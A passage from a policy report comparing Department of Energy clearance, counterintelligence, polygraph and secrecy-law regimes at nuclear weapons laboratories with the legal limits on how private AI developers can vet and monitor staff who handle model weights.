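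Lin's job with simulation codes would probably not require any of this, although officials can add other posts that could significantly affect national security. Before nominating a post, managers must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the program unnecessary for it and, if so, use those controls where practicable. An AI company could usefully adopt the same rule, because it has to trust fewer people if no single person can retrieve the weights from its server.

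A private AI company would find the medical reviews harder to adopt. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can require a medical examination of a current employee only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Requiring a yearly psychological evaluation for everyone near the model weights would risk a lawsuit over whether it was necessary.

### When DOE says no

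Suppose DOE decides it cannot resolve its doubts about Lin's brother. It sends her a letter that explains its reasons in as much detail as national security permits. She has 20 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, who is a DOE attorney. She can bring a lawyer at her own expense, call witnesses and ask for subpoenas. Either side can appeal an unfavorable decision to a three-member panel, on which only one member may come from the security field. The hearing should start within 60 days of her request, and the panel should decide within 45 days of receiving the record, but she gains no rights if DOE misses these targets.

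DOE can rely on evidence that Lin never sees in full. It can count a confidential informant's statement against her without cross-examination if the head of the agency that supplied the statement certifies that naming the informant would substantially harm the national interest. In such cases the Secretary of Energy may personally make the final decision.

The administrative judge deciding whether an employee keeps her clearance must not consider how much losing her would hurt DOE's program. This may be the hardest part of the process for a company to imitate, because the people judging an engineer's security risk would work for executives who need her to finish the next model on time. A company could let its security chief overrule the research director, but the board could revoke that authority whenever it became inconvenient.

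The courts offer Lin little help. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy facility in Washington State that serviced Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier gun convictions that he had not disclosed, and a past drinking problem. He lost his job and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures but could not review its reasons for refusing the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that it is for the executive branch to predict whether a person might betray secrets.

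Federal appeals courts have since also applied *Egan* to lawsuits, including many by people who say an agency denied them a clearance because of their race or national origin. Judges will sometimes hear a claim that an agency broke its own rules, and they disagree about which constitutional claims they can hear. Under the Court's reasoning, Congress could allow more review by passing a statute that specifically provides for it.

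### The same applicant at an AI company

Lin then applies to the San Francisco developer, which also wants to know about her brother. If the developer hires a firm to check her background, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell her in a separate document and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy. A federal agency can postpone giving her the copy during a national security investigation, but the developer cannot.

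The firm can confirm her degrees and jobs, search court records and talk to her references. It cannot search FBI or intelligence files, and it will learn little in Wuhan. In 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that does this kind of research, and detained five of its local staff. Lin may describe her brother's work honestly, but the developer has to take her word for it. If she lies, the developer can fire her, but she would not face the federal charge that a false SF-86 can bring, because her answers went to a private company.

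California law also limits how employers vet staff. They generally cannot ask about convictions before making a conditional offer, and they cannot demand applicants' social media passwords. They can obtain a credit report only on specific legal grounds, one of which is that the job involves access to trade secrets. State law protects workers who use cannabis off duty, except in jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance.

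The California law that most worries security specialists is the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which applies when an outside firm compiles a report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer has to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorization and let the person request a copy. A violation can cost $10,000 per person, even if the actual harm is smaller. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate."

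Lyons has a point about applicants. If a background-check firm reports that an applicant's brother probably works for Chinese intelligence, she can ask for the report and learn what the firm knows. If she is a spy, she can warn her handlers. But the advance disclosure rule does not apply when an employer investigates an existing employee whom it suspects of wrongdoing. Much of California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) also does not apply to research by the company's own staff, so a large developer could do more of the vetting itself. Employees and applicants could still use the state's general privacy law to ask what information the developer holds about them. Just Security suggests that Congress override the procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs, which would be a much smaller change than a federal clearance for AI staff.

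Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act mainly affects door locks and monitoring. It requires a private company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of a person's iris, hand or face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without showing any other harm. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists this law and ICRAA among the obstacles to monitoring staff. The Illinois law is easier to comply with than that list suggests, because an employer can make signing the release a condition of the job.

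### When an employer may ask where someone comes from

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from rejecting applicants because of their national origin. If the developer turns Lin away because she was born in China, it breaks the law. A rule against hiring people whose close relatives work for the Chinese state is harder to judge, since it would also exclude an engineer from Ohio whose sister took such a job. But the rule would mostly exclude people born in China, and Lin could argue that it discriminates in effect. The developer would then have to show that the rule was necessary for its business. Federal agencies largely stopped bringing such cases in 2025, but Lin could still sue on her own.

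Title VII's national security exemption lets an employer reject someone who fails a security requirement for the job, but only if the requirement belongs to a security program under a federal statute or executive order. Livermore can therefore use the exemption, but a private AI developer's own vetting program would not qualify, even if it copied the Q process question by question. California's discrimination law has a similar exception for security regulations set by the federal or state government.

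The immigration law that bars most citizens-only hiring protects permanent residents and refugees, but not people on temporary work visas. The developer could therefore refuse to hire Lin's former classmate because he holds a temporary visa, as long as his nationality was not the real reason. It could exclude permanent residents as well only if the government required the restriction or the Attorney General found it essential for doing business with the government.

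Companies have disagreed with the government about when that exception applies. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to hire them. SpaceX had said that export control law restricted its hiring. The department replied that those rules let companies employ refugees and asylum holders on the same terms as citizens. It dropped the case in early 2025, before any court decided who was right.

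Lin has a better chance in court against the developer than against DOE. The developer does not owe her a hearing, but she can challenge its reasons before a jury. If DOE refused her a clearance, *Egan* would largely prevent her from doing so. The developer could reduce this advantage for some jobs by taking on a classified contract, which would require a facility clearance. The government would then decide who could do the classified work, while jobs outside the contract would remain under the ordinary rules.

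### The five private tiers

Thiergart and colleagues designed their private clearance to work within these limits. Every position gets a Sensitivity Level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people with custody of the model weights. Everyone fills in the private version of the SF-86, and the obligations and checks increase with the level.

| Level | What the employee accepts | How the company checks |
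|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A nondisclosure agreement and notice of monitoring | Basic background checks, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and limits outside jobs | Deeper vetting and closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also gives notice of travel and accepts that critical operations need two people's approval | Also interviews the employee and references |
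| SenL-5 | Also follows rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems |

The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only someone at SenL-5 may enter a protected area without an escort, and two such people must be present at all times. Lin would need direct access to the weights to train models, so she would probably be at one of the top two levels.

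The draft calls this the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs," but also calls private vetting "inherently limited." A later version of the rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, lets a company either use the five levels by itself or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides who may have access. The task force says the partnership would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority.

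Congress has already given nuclear power companies some of the access to government records that AI developers lack. Since 1986 these companies have had to fingerprint people who will have unescorted access to their plants. The FBI checks the prints, and the company receives any criminal history through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Similar access would help an AI developer find convictions that an applicant had concealed. It would not help much with Lin, who has no criminal record, because the doubts about her concern her relatives.

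Some security experts would rather rely less on judging character. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. It recommends vetting designed for people with sensitive AI access, but vetting is not among the participants' top ten priorities. Protecting models inside secure hardware ranked fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights ranked eighth. This ranking makes more sense for protecting weights than for protecting training methods.

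### The dispute over foreign staff

Any rule against foreign staff would affect a large part of the industry. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. It also cites a count by MacroPolo, a research group, in which 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other major AI conferences had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Neither figure shows how many people a citizens-only rule would exclude, because many of these researchers, like Lin, have become citizens, and others work outside the United States. The companies do not publish their own numbers.

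Supporters of restrictions point to recent cases. In October 2026 Mint reported a warning from Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. She said a spy can learn a lot from a company's plans and partners without stealing a model. Earlier that month, federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. In January a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China.

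These cases show that the threat from insiders is real, but they don't show that citizenship is a good way to identify which insiders are a threat. The charges against the OpenAI engineer are unproven, and Mint's account mentions no foreign government. Nobody has published a comparison of how often foreign and American staff at AI companies steal secrets.

A better argument for restrictions rests on family ties and missing records, not on an assumption that foreigners are less loyal. China can threaten a researcher's parents, and its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organizations to support the state's intelligence work. A company also cannot properly check a life spent mostly in China. The executive order on clearances addresses this by requiring ten years of the person's life that investigators can examine. The SL5 Task Force still lists equivalent screening for noncitizens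 as an open question. But this argument applies to Lin almost as much as to a Chinese citizen. A citizenship rule would let her in and keep out a Canadian whose background the company could easily check.

Opponents worry that the excluded researchers would go to foreign competitors, and Just Security argues that broad restrictions would have this effect. China recruits them through programs such as Qiming. The bomb project itself relied on foreigners, including Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

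A proposal in Just Security would have companies vet staff by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality. The test comes from arms export rules and covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models would get the fuller review, and those who could move the weights would face the closest scrutiny. This seems a better use of a company's effort than a citizenship rule, and it is easier to defend under discrimination law. But the company would depend on applicants to describe their contacts truthfully, unless the government helped with vetting.

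AI companies may not remain free to decide which employees have access to their models. In June 2026 an export control order led Anthropic to suspend its foreign employees' access to two of its models for more than two weeks.

### What vetting missed in Klaus Fuchs

Government vetting has also failed at a weapons laboratory. The wartime bomb project investigated the loyalty, integrity and discretion of people with access to its secrets (Relyea, 2017). Officials had been warned about Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had joined the Communist Party before fleeing to Britain in 1933, but he still reached Los Alamos in August 1944. By then he had been spying for the Soviet Union for about three years. In 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

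MI5, the British security service, had received a report from a German consulate in 1934 that Fuchs was a communist. Officials gave it little weight because the Nazi government had reason to smear refugees. Britain needed physicists, so it cleared him for atomic work, made him a citizen in 1942 and sent him to America with its scientific mission. American officials accepted Britain's assurance about him instead of investigating him themselves. Today, section 2165 lets DOE accept another investigation only if a US agency conducted it and granted a clearance. An AI company that relied on a supplier's private vetting would take the same kind of risk the Americans took in 1944.

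A citizenship rule would not have kept every spy out of Los Alamos. Supporters of restricting foreign staff can reasonably cite Fuchs, but Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also passed the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union, were born in New York.

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs, whom vetting had missed, when they found evidence of his spying in Soviet messages in 1949. He confessed the following January. The rule that two people must be present around the weights might stop someone like him from copying a model, but he could still remember how the company had trained it.

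## Counterintelligence offices and polygraph tests

The codebreakers who exposed Klaus Fuchs had evidence that no background check could have found. DOE now has a counterintelligence office whose staff can receive such evidence and act on it inside the laboratories. AI companies also employ people to look for spies, but those people rely mostly on what they can see on the company's own premises and computers.

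### What the counterintelligence offices do

DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence has a headquarters staff and field offices at the laboratories. In February, the Department of Energy (2026) approved an order that makes the office's director responsible for all counterintelligence work at DOE sites, including those that contractors run. A senior counterintelligence officer leads the work at each laboratory. That officer may work for the contractor but also reports to the director, who must agree to the appointment, so Triad can't replace the officer at Los Alamos on its own.

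Most of the daily routine comes from the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Program* (2004), an order that the newer one did not cancel. Laboratory staff must report official trips to countries on DOE's sensitive list, even if they hold no clearance, and DOE's own federal employees must report private trips there too. A counterintelligence officer can brief them before they go and question them when they return. Staff must also report odd requests from foreigners, such as to carry a letter home and mail it in the United States. One report usually means little, but an officer who reads hundreds may notice that the same institute keeps approaching people from the same team.

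The laboratory must request a search of other agencies' records 30 days before a foreign visitor's visit starts if the visitor comes from a sensitive country, will enter a security area or will discuss a sensitive subject. Some sites can skip the 30-day notice for short visits that involve no sensitive subject or security area. The host also gets a briefing. In an old leaflet, the Department of Energy promised hosts information on how the visitor's country gathers intelligence and which technologies at the site its intelligence services want. If the counterintelligence officer and the laboratory's managers disagree about a visitor, the case goes to the head of NNSA under the 2026 order, so the officer can't block a visit alone.

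When something looks wrong, the officers open an inquiry, which the 2004 order calls "administrative fact-finding." They can examine the laboratory's records and computer systems, but the order gives them no power to arrest anyone or tap a phone. A separate Department of Energy (DOE) order on insider threats provides for a central team that monitors what users do on DOE's networks. If the officers find any sign that classified information may have reached a foreign power, section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 1995 requires DOE to tell the FBI immediately. The FBI can then ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, for permission to search the suspect's home or listen to his calls. The FBI must show probable cause that he is working for a foreign power.

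An AI company could copy most of a counterintelligence office's routine work, such as briefing travelers, asking them about suspicious approaches and looking up visitors in public sources. But its briefers would not know what a foreign intelligence service had just told its officers to collect, and it could not check visitors against the CIA's files. Like anyone else, a company can report a suspect to the FBI. DOE also gets information back, because section 811 requires the FBI to tell a department what it learns about espionage involving the department's own people.

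### Directive 61 and the reports of 1999

Before 1998, DOE's counterintelligence staff worked in many separate program offices, and some observers cited by the Congressional Research Service (2003) thought the staff had far too little money. In July 1997, DOE briefed senior officials on two decades of Chinese efforts to get American weapons information, according to an account on the Federation of American Scientists website. In February 1998, President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61, which ordered DOE to set up an independent counterintelligence office under a senior FBI official. Clinton (1999) said the counterintelligence budget had grown from $2 million to $31 million since 1995.

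In a report published on May 25, 1999, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox said that China had spied for decades and had stolen classified information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, which arms submarine missiles. Intelligence officials who assessed the damage that spring agreed that espionage had probably helped China develop its weapons faster, but they could not say how much China owed to spying and how much to published work, contacts with scientists and its own research.

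DOE had planned 46 actions to carry out Directive 61. The day after the Cox report appeared, DOE's under secretary asked for a check on the department's progress on them, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Status of the U.S. Department of Energy's Counterintelligence Implementation* (1999).

In June a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, published its own report. The panel thought some people had exaggerated the losses to China, but it blamed DOE for "organizational disarray, managerial neglect, and a culture of arrogance" at both headquarters and the laboratories. An FBI official who came to DOE in 1988 to evaluate its counterintelligence program could not get access to the managers above the counterintelligence division. In 1997 government auditors found that Los Alamos and Sandia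 were running background checks on only about one in twenty visitors from sensitive countries.

These laboratories already had a secrecy statute, Q clearances, federal prosecutors and armed guards. Their main problem was poor management, and a company can improve its own management without anybody's permission. An AI developer's board could give its head of counterintelligence a separate budget and the right to report directly to the chief executive, much as DOE's counterintelligence chief gained direct access to the Secretary. The laboratories' experience suggests that new legal powers would do little for a company whose managers ignored the people using them.

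Congress responded to the scandal by creating NNSA, with its own counterintelligence office. This left DOE with two such offices, and it complained that the arrangement did not work. In 2006 Congress let DOE merge them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy*, and the department combined counterintelligence with foreign intelligence in its present office.

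### Who takes a polygraph test

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and heart activity while an examiner asks questions. DOE's questions cover espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information and unauthorized contact with foreigners.

A Q clearance does not by itself require a polygraph. Part 709 of DOE's regulations, which opens with the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions*, requires a counterintelligence evaluation at least once every five years for people in certain groups. These include everyone who sees Top Secret Restricted Data more than twice in a quarter and everyone with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. The evaluation may include a polygraph, and DOE can require one if it finds signs of a hidden tie to a foreign power. DOE can also pick people at random from a wider pool,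 which includes the administrators of classified computer systems. The closest counterparts to these administrators at an AI company would be the engineers who run the servers that hold the model weights.

DOE can also order a test about a specific incident if the facts point to a foreign connection. An employee may refuse any of these tests, but someone who already works in a covered position then loses access to the classified information that position involves. If the employee works directly for DOE, the department may not record the refusal in the personnel file, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The Code's *Limits on use of polygraph examination results* also bars DOE and its contractors from punishing someone, or recommending against access, solely because of a bad or inconclusive result.

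DOE's polygraph rules were once stricter. Congress told the department to reconsider them in light of a scientific review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The review examined 57 studies and concluded that tests about a specific incident could separate liars from truthful people much better than chance, though far from perfectly, when the subjects weren't trained to beat the test. It found the polygraph too inaccurate to justify federal agencies' reliance on it for general employee screening.

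Polygraph screening is difficult because spies are rare. In the council's example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test's accuracy is near the top of the range the studies found. If examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people also fail, and only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people fail, eight of the ten spies pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

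DOE first responded in April 2003 by proposing to keep its rules almost unchanged. The Department of Energy (2005) then proposed a version that would cut the number of people who had to take screening tests, add random selection as a deterrent and bar punishment based on the result alone. It adopted revised rules in its *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006). These fit the evidence better, because DOE must now investigate further after a failed test before anyone loses a job. The tests might deter spies who believe in them even if the polygraph doesn't work, but that effect is hard to measure.

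### What private employers may not do

An AI company could not adopt even this milder program. The U.S. Code's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1988) bars private employers from giving employees or applicants a lie detector test, suggesting that they take one, or asking about the result of a test that somebody else gave. Workers cannot waive these rights in advance, even in an employment contract, and they can sue for reinstatement and lost pay if an employer violates the Act.

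The laboratories' contractors are private employers too. DOE can polygraph their staff because the U.S. Code's *Exemptions* (2024) permits the federal government to test its contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes in connection with atomic energy defense work. Triad may not give the test itself, because the Labor Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), limit the national security exemptions to tests by the federal government.

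The exemption for the Defense Department is broader. It covers "any employee of any contractor of such Department," whether or not the employee works on the contract. Read literally, it would let the government test an AI developer's whole research staff once the developer had sold a model to the Pentagon. But the exemption only removes a prohibition, so the government would still need a way to make the staff agree, such as a term in the contract.

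A company that has suffered a theft may ask an employee to take a polygraph as part of an investigation into that theft, if he had access to what is missing and the company reasonably suspects he was involved. It must first give him a signed statement that explains the incident and the grounds for suspecting him. He can refuse, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adverse employment action under ongoing investigation exemption* bars the company from punishing him for refusing or failing the test unless it has additional evidence. California goes further and bars private employers from making a polygraph a condition of keeping a job.

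Under the Act, a security firm whose guards protect proprietary information may polygraph applicants for those jobs. An AI developer that hires such a firm could therefore have a server-room guard who passed a polygraph, but it may not ask the engineers who work inside the room to take one.

### What AI companies do instead

AI companies say little in public about how they watch their staff, but the main methods are familiar from other industries. Insider-risk teams look for employees who might leak or steal, using logs of who opened a file, copied it or tried to send it outside. Companies train staff to recognize suspicious messages and approaches. They also divide work into compartments, so that each engineer sees only the projects she needs. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that people working on OpenAI's o1 model had to check that colleagues were on the project before discussing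 it in shared offices. Anthropic said in May 2025 that access to its model weights required approval from two people.

A company can do all this under its own contracts, but it still has to decide that security is worth the delay.

A Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026 suggests that OpenAI's managers were often reluctant to prioritize security. It appeared a month after the company disclosed the hidden recorder, and several former employees said the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had complained about security to senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

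They complained mainly that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read about projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and GitHub. Three people said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often altered for their own purposes.

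OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments. It said that the shared repository does not contain model weights or critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It has restricted access to sensitive research and now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

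The complaints come from people who did not give their names, and the company's reply answers some of them. But outsiders have reached OpenAI's internal systems at least twice. In 2023 a hacker got into Slack channels open to the whole company and took details about GPT-4. This July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository. (Another firm claimed in October to have entered Anthropic's Slack channels and seen sensitive discussions of its models. Anthropic said that the data included some business contacts and basic account records.)

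Managers at the weapons laboratories faced a similar conflict, which the Congressional Research Service (2006) described as an inherent tension between science and security. AI researchers also come from a field that used to publish nearly everything. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. The president and Congress eventually forced the managers at DOE to change, but an AI company's managers answer to a board and investors, who may want speed as much as the managers do.

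### A warning from abroad

Paul Hale, a fictional engineer, was born in Ohio and has gambling debts. While on vacation in Lisbon, he meets an officer of a foreign intelligence service, who offers to pay the debts in return for secrets, and Hale agrees. A few weeks later, a CIA source inside that service reports the recruitment.

If Hale works at Livermore, the CIA passes the report to the FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the United States, and the FBI must share it with DOE in good time. The laboratory's counterintelligence officer is cleared to read it and can check whether Hale reported his trip, what he said about it, and which classified files he has opened since. The FBI gives DOE a written assessment of how any action might affect the investigation, and DOE decides whether to leave him in place. Congress added that step in 2000, after a dispute over why the Los Alamos scientist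 Wen Ho Lee had kept his access while the FBI investigated him. DOE can also suspend Hale's clearance or order a polygraph about the Lisbon meeting.

If Hale works at an AI developer in San Francisco, the report still goes to the FBI, but section 811 does not require the FBI to tell a private company about it. Intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people of threats of killing, serious injury or kidnapping, but that duty does not cover the theft of secrets.

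The FBI may choose to warn the company anyway. The CIA's report is classified, so if nobody at the company holds a clearance, the FBI would normally need the CIA's consent to give an unclassified version. That version could say only that a foreign service is interested in the training team, or it could name Hale. The CIA has good reason to refuse, because few people in the foreign service know about Hale, and if the company suddenly locks him out, the service may work out who talked. A security chief with a clearance could hear more, but the CIA would still worry about what she did next.

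Once the company has Hale's name, it can review his logs, move him to less sensitive work or fire him, since California employers generally need no reason to dismiss someone. The company is freer in this respect than DOE, which cannot permanently revoke his clearance without first giving him a hearing if he asks for one. But if the FBI asks the company to leave him alone for six months while agents watch him, the company has to decide whether to keep a probable spy near its model weights.

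The company still can't search Hale's apartment or read his bank statements. It can ask him to take a polygraph only if it has a specific loss and explains its suspicion in writing, and it can't put the CIA's report in that explanation. If the logs show that he copied files from somebody else's project, that might establish both the loss and the grounds for suspicion. The FBI can ask him to take its own test, and the company can give him time off work to take it but can't receive the result.

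If the FBI tells the company nothing, the company has only its logs. Hale can learn a training method at his desk and describe it over dinner in Lisbon, and the logs will show only that an engineer read files he needed for his job.

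## Criminal penalties for disclosing secrets

If agents could prove what Paul Hale told his contact in Lisbon, federal prosecutors could charge him whether he worked at Livermore or at an AI developer, but the charges would differ. If he disclosed a weapons secret, prosecutors would have to prove what the information was about and what he intended or expected. If he disclosed a training method, they would usually have to prove that it was a trade secret and that he meant someone to profit from it or knew that a foreign government would benefit.

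### Crimes under the Atomic Energy Act

The Act's main secrecy offenses are in sections 2274 to 2277 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

| Section | What it punishes | What the person must have intended or known | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Giving Restricted Data to anyone, or trying or conspiring to | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and $100,000 |
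| 2274(b) | The same acts | Reason to believe that someone will use the data in either way | 10 years and $50,000 |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data, or trying or conspiring to | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison and $100,000 |
| 2276 | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying certain documents and objects that contain Restricted Data | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison and $20,000 |
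| 2277 | Giving Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, if the giver is or was an official, service member, contractor, licensee or employee of one | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorized | $12,500 and no prison term |

A general sentencing law lets judges raise the fines for the first four offenses to $250,000.

Section 2274 applies to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully," so it covers a thief as well as an employee. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the data were valuable, that the laboratory guarded them well or that anyone paid for them. The U.S. Code gives prosecutors ten years to bring charges under the first three sections. The usual federal limit, which applies to trade secret theft, is five years.

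The penalty in section 2277 is surprisingly light. If a weapons designer tells her uncleared husband how a warhead works, with no thought of any foreign country, the Atomic Energy Act sets only a fine. But the Act leaves other criminal laws in force, and the Espionage Act can punish some of these disclosures more severely.

Under section 2280 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can also act before a disclosure, by asking a court for an order against someone who DOE believes is about to violate the Act, as happened to *The Progressive*. Smaller offenses protect the sites. For example, taking unauthorized photographs of equipment there that the President has designated as sensitive carries up to a year in prison.

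### Fines on the laboratories' contractors

Since 1999 DOE has also been able to fine the companies that run the laboratories. The U.S. Code's *Civil monetary penalties for violations of Department of Energy regulations* sets a limit of $100,000 per violation, which adjustments for inflation have raised to $187,668. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties*, each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The company is responsible for its employees' violations, but DOE can't fine the employees.

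DOE starts from the full fine if a violation harmed national security or was highly likely to, from half for significant carelessness, and from a tenth for lesser violations. A contractor that finds and promptly reports its own violation can get up to half off, and DOE may waive the fine if the contractor also fixes the problem. DOE does not accept a shortage of money as an excuse. It can also reduce the contractor's fee, which may cost the contractor more than the fine.

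In October 2006, police searching a trailer in Los Alamos for drugs found classified documents that Jessica Quintana, who worked for a laboratory subcontractor, had taken home. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and got two years' probation. In July 2007, DOE proposed fines of $3 million for the University of California, which had run the laboratory until June 2006, and $300,000 for the new operator. Although no foreign government was involved, these fines gave the managers a strong reason to stop other workers from taking classified documents home.

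An AI developer can use contracts to put similar pressure on its suppliers. A cloud company that stores model weights could agree to lose part of its fee after a security failure, as long as the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm. A developer can't credibly fine itself, but California's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation of SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights, and to follow it. Each developer writes its own framework, so it could make compliance easier by keeping the framework vague.

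DOE's rules may not be permanent. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (May 2026) would have made two sets of rules expire after a year unless the department renewed them: the procedures for fining contractors and the program that hears contractor employees' complaints of retaliation. DOE later withdrew that version and plans to use the ordinary rulemaking process, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*. DOE would keep its statutory power to fine contractors even if the procedures expired.

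### The Espionage Act

The Espionage Act of 1917 covers information "relating to the national defense," whether or not it concerns nuclear weapons. Section 793 of Title 18 makes it a crime to willfully give such information to someone who isn't entitled to it, or to keep it without authority. If the information isn't in a document or other object, prosecutors must also prove that the person had reason to believe it could be used to harm the United States or help another country. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, which also applies to someone who loses documents through gross negligence.

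Section 794 makes it a crime to give defense information to a foreign government, and carries up to life in prison. Congress removed the death penalty from the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy offenses in 1969, but section 794 still allows it when the information directly concerned nuclear weapons.

In Espionage Act cases, courts have generally required proof that the government kept the information closely held. If an AI developer trains a model on classified military plans under a Pentagon contract, an employee who leaks the model could violate the Act. The Act probably doesn't cover the weights of the developer's commercial models, however useful they would be to a foreign army, because the company, not the government, keeps them secret. Prosecutors might argue that the Act covers a commercial model once the military depends on it, but they would be asking a court to extend the Act.

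### Laws that protect an AI company

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime. Section 1831 covers theft to benefit foreign governments, and section 1832 covers commercial theft. Several other laws punish particular ways of getting secrets or sending them abroad.

| Law | What it punishes | What prosecutors must prove about intent | Maximum penalty for a person |
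|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage, section 1831 | Stealing, copying, passing on or receiving a trade secret | The person intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, its agent or an organization it controls | 15 years and $5 million |
| Theft of trade secrets, section 1832 | The same acts | The person intended someone other than the owner to profit, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer | 10 years and $250,000 |
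| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Getting information from a computer, or part of one, that the person may not enter | The person entered intentionally | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit, to further another offense, or to get information worth over $5,000 |
| Wiretap Act | Secretly intercepting private conversations or messages, or trying to | The person acted intentionally | 5 years and $250,000 |
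| Export Control Reform Act | Exporting controlled technology without a required license | The person acted willfully | 20 years and $1 million |

Under both trade secret offenses, prosecutors have to prove, as the company would in a civil suit, that the information was valuable and that the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the company's security becomes part of the case. If they charge an attempt or a conspiracy, they can usually succeed by proving that the defendant believed he was stealing a trade secret.

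Section 1832 also did not always cover software that a company built for its own use, a gap that would have mattered to AI developers. Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer, copied the bank's trading software in 2009 as he was leaving for a competitor. A jury convicted him, but an appeals court reversed the verdict because Goldman used the software itself and never meant to sell it. In December 2012 Congress extended the law to secrets related to products or services "used in or intended for use in" commerce. That wording probably covers a model that a developer keeps for its own research, though a defendant could still contest that reading.

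The computer crime law's ban on exceeding authorized access doesn't cover insiders who misuse information they are allowed to open. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a license plate database for money. He was entitled to use the database, so he had not exceeded his access, however improper his reason. An engineer who is allowed to open the model weights therefore doesn't violate this provision by copying them for a rival, but an engineer without access does if she uses a colleague's password to reach them. The Court left open whether a written rule is enough to put part of a system off-limits, so a company should use a technical lock.

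The export offense carries the longest sentence, but it applies only to technology the government has placed under export controls. It also covers releasing that technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as a "deemed export."

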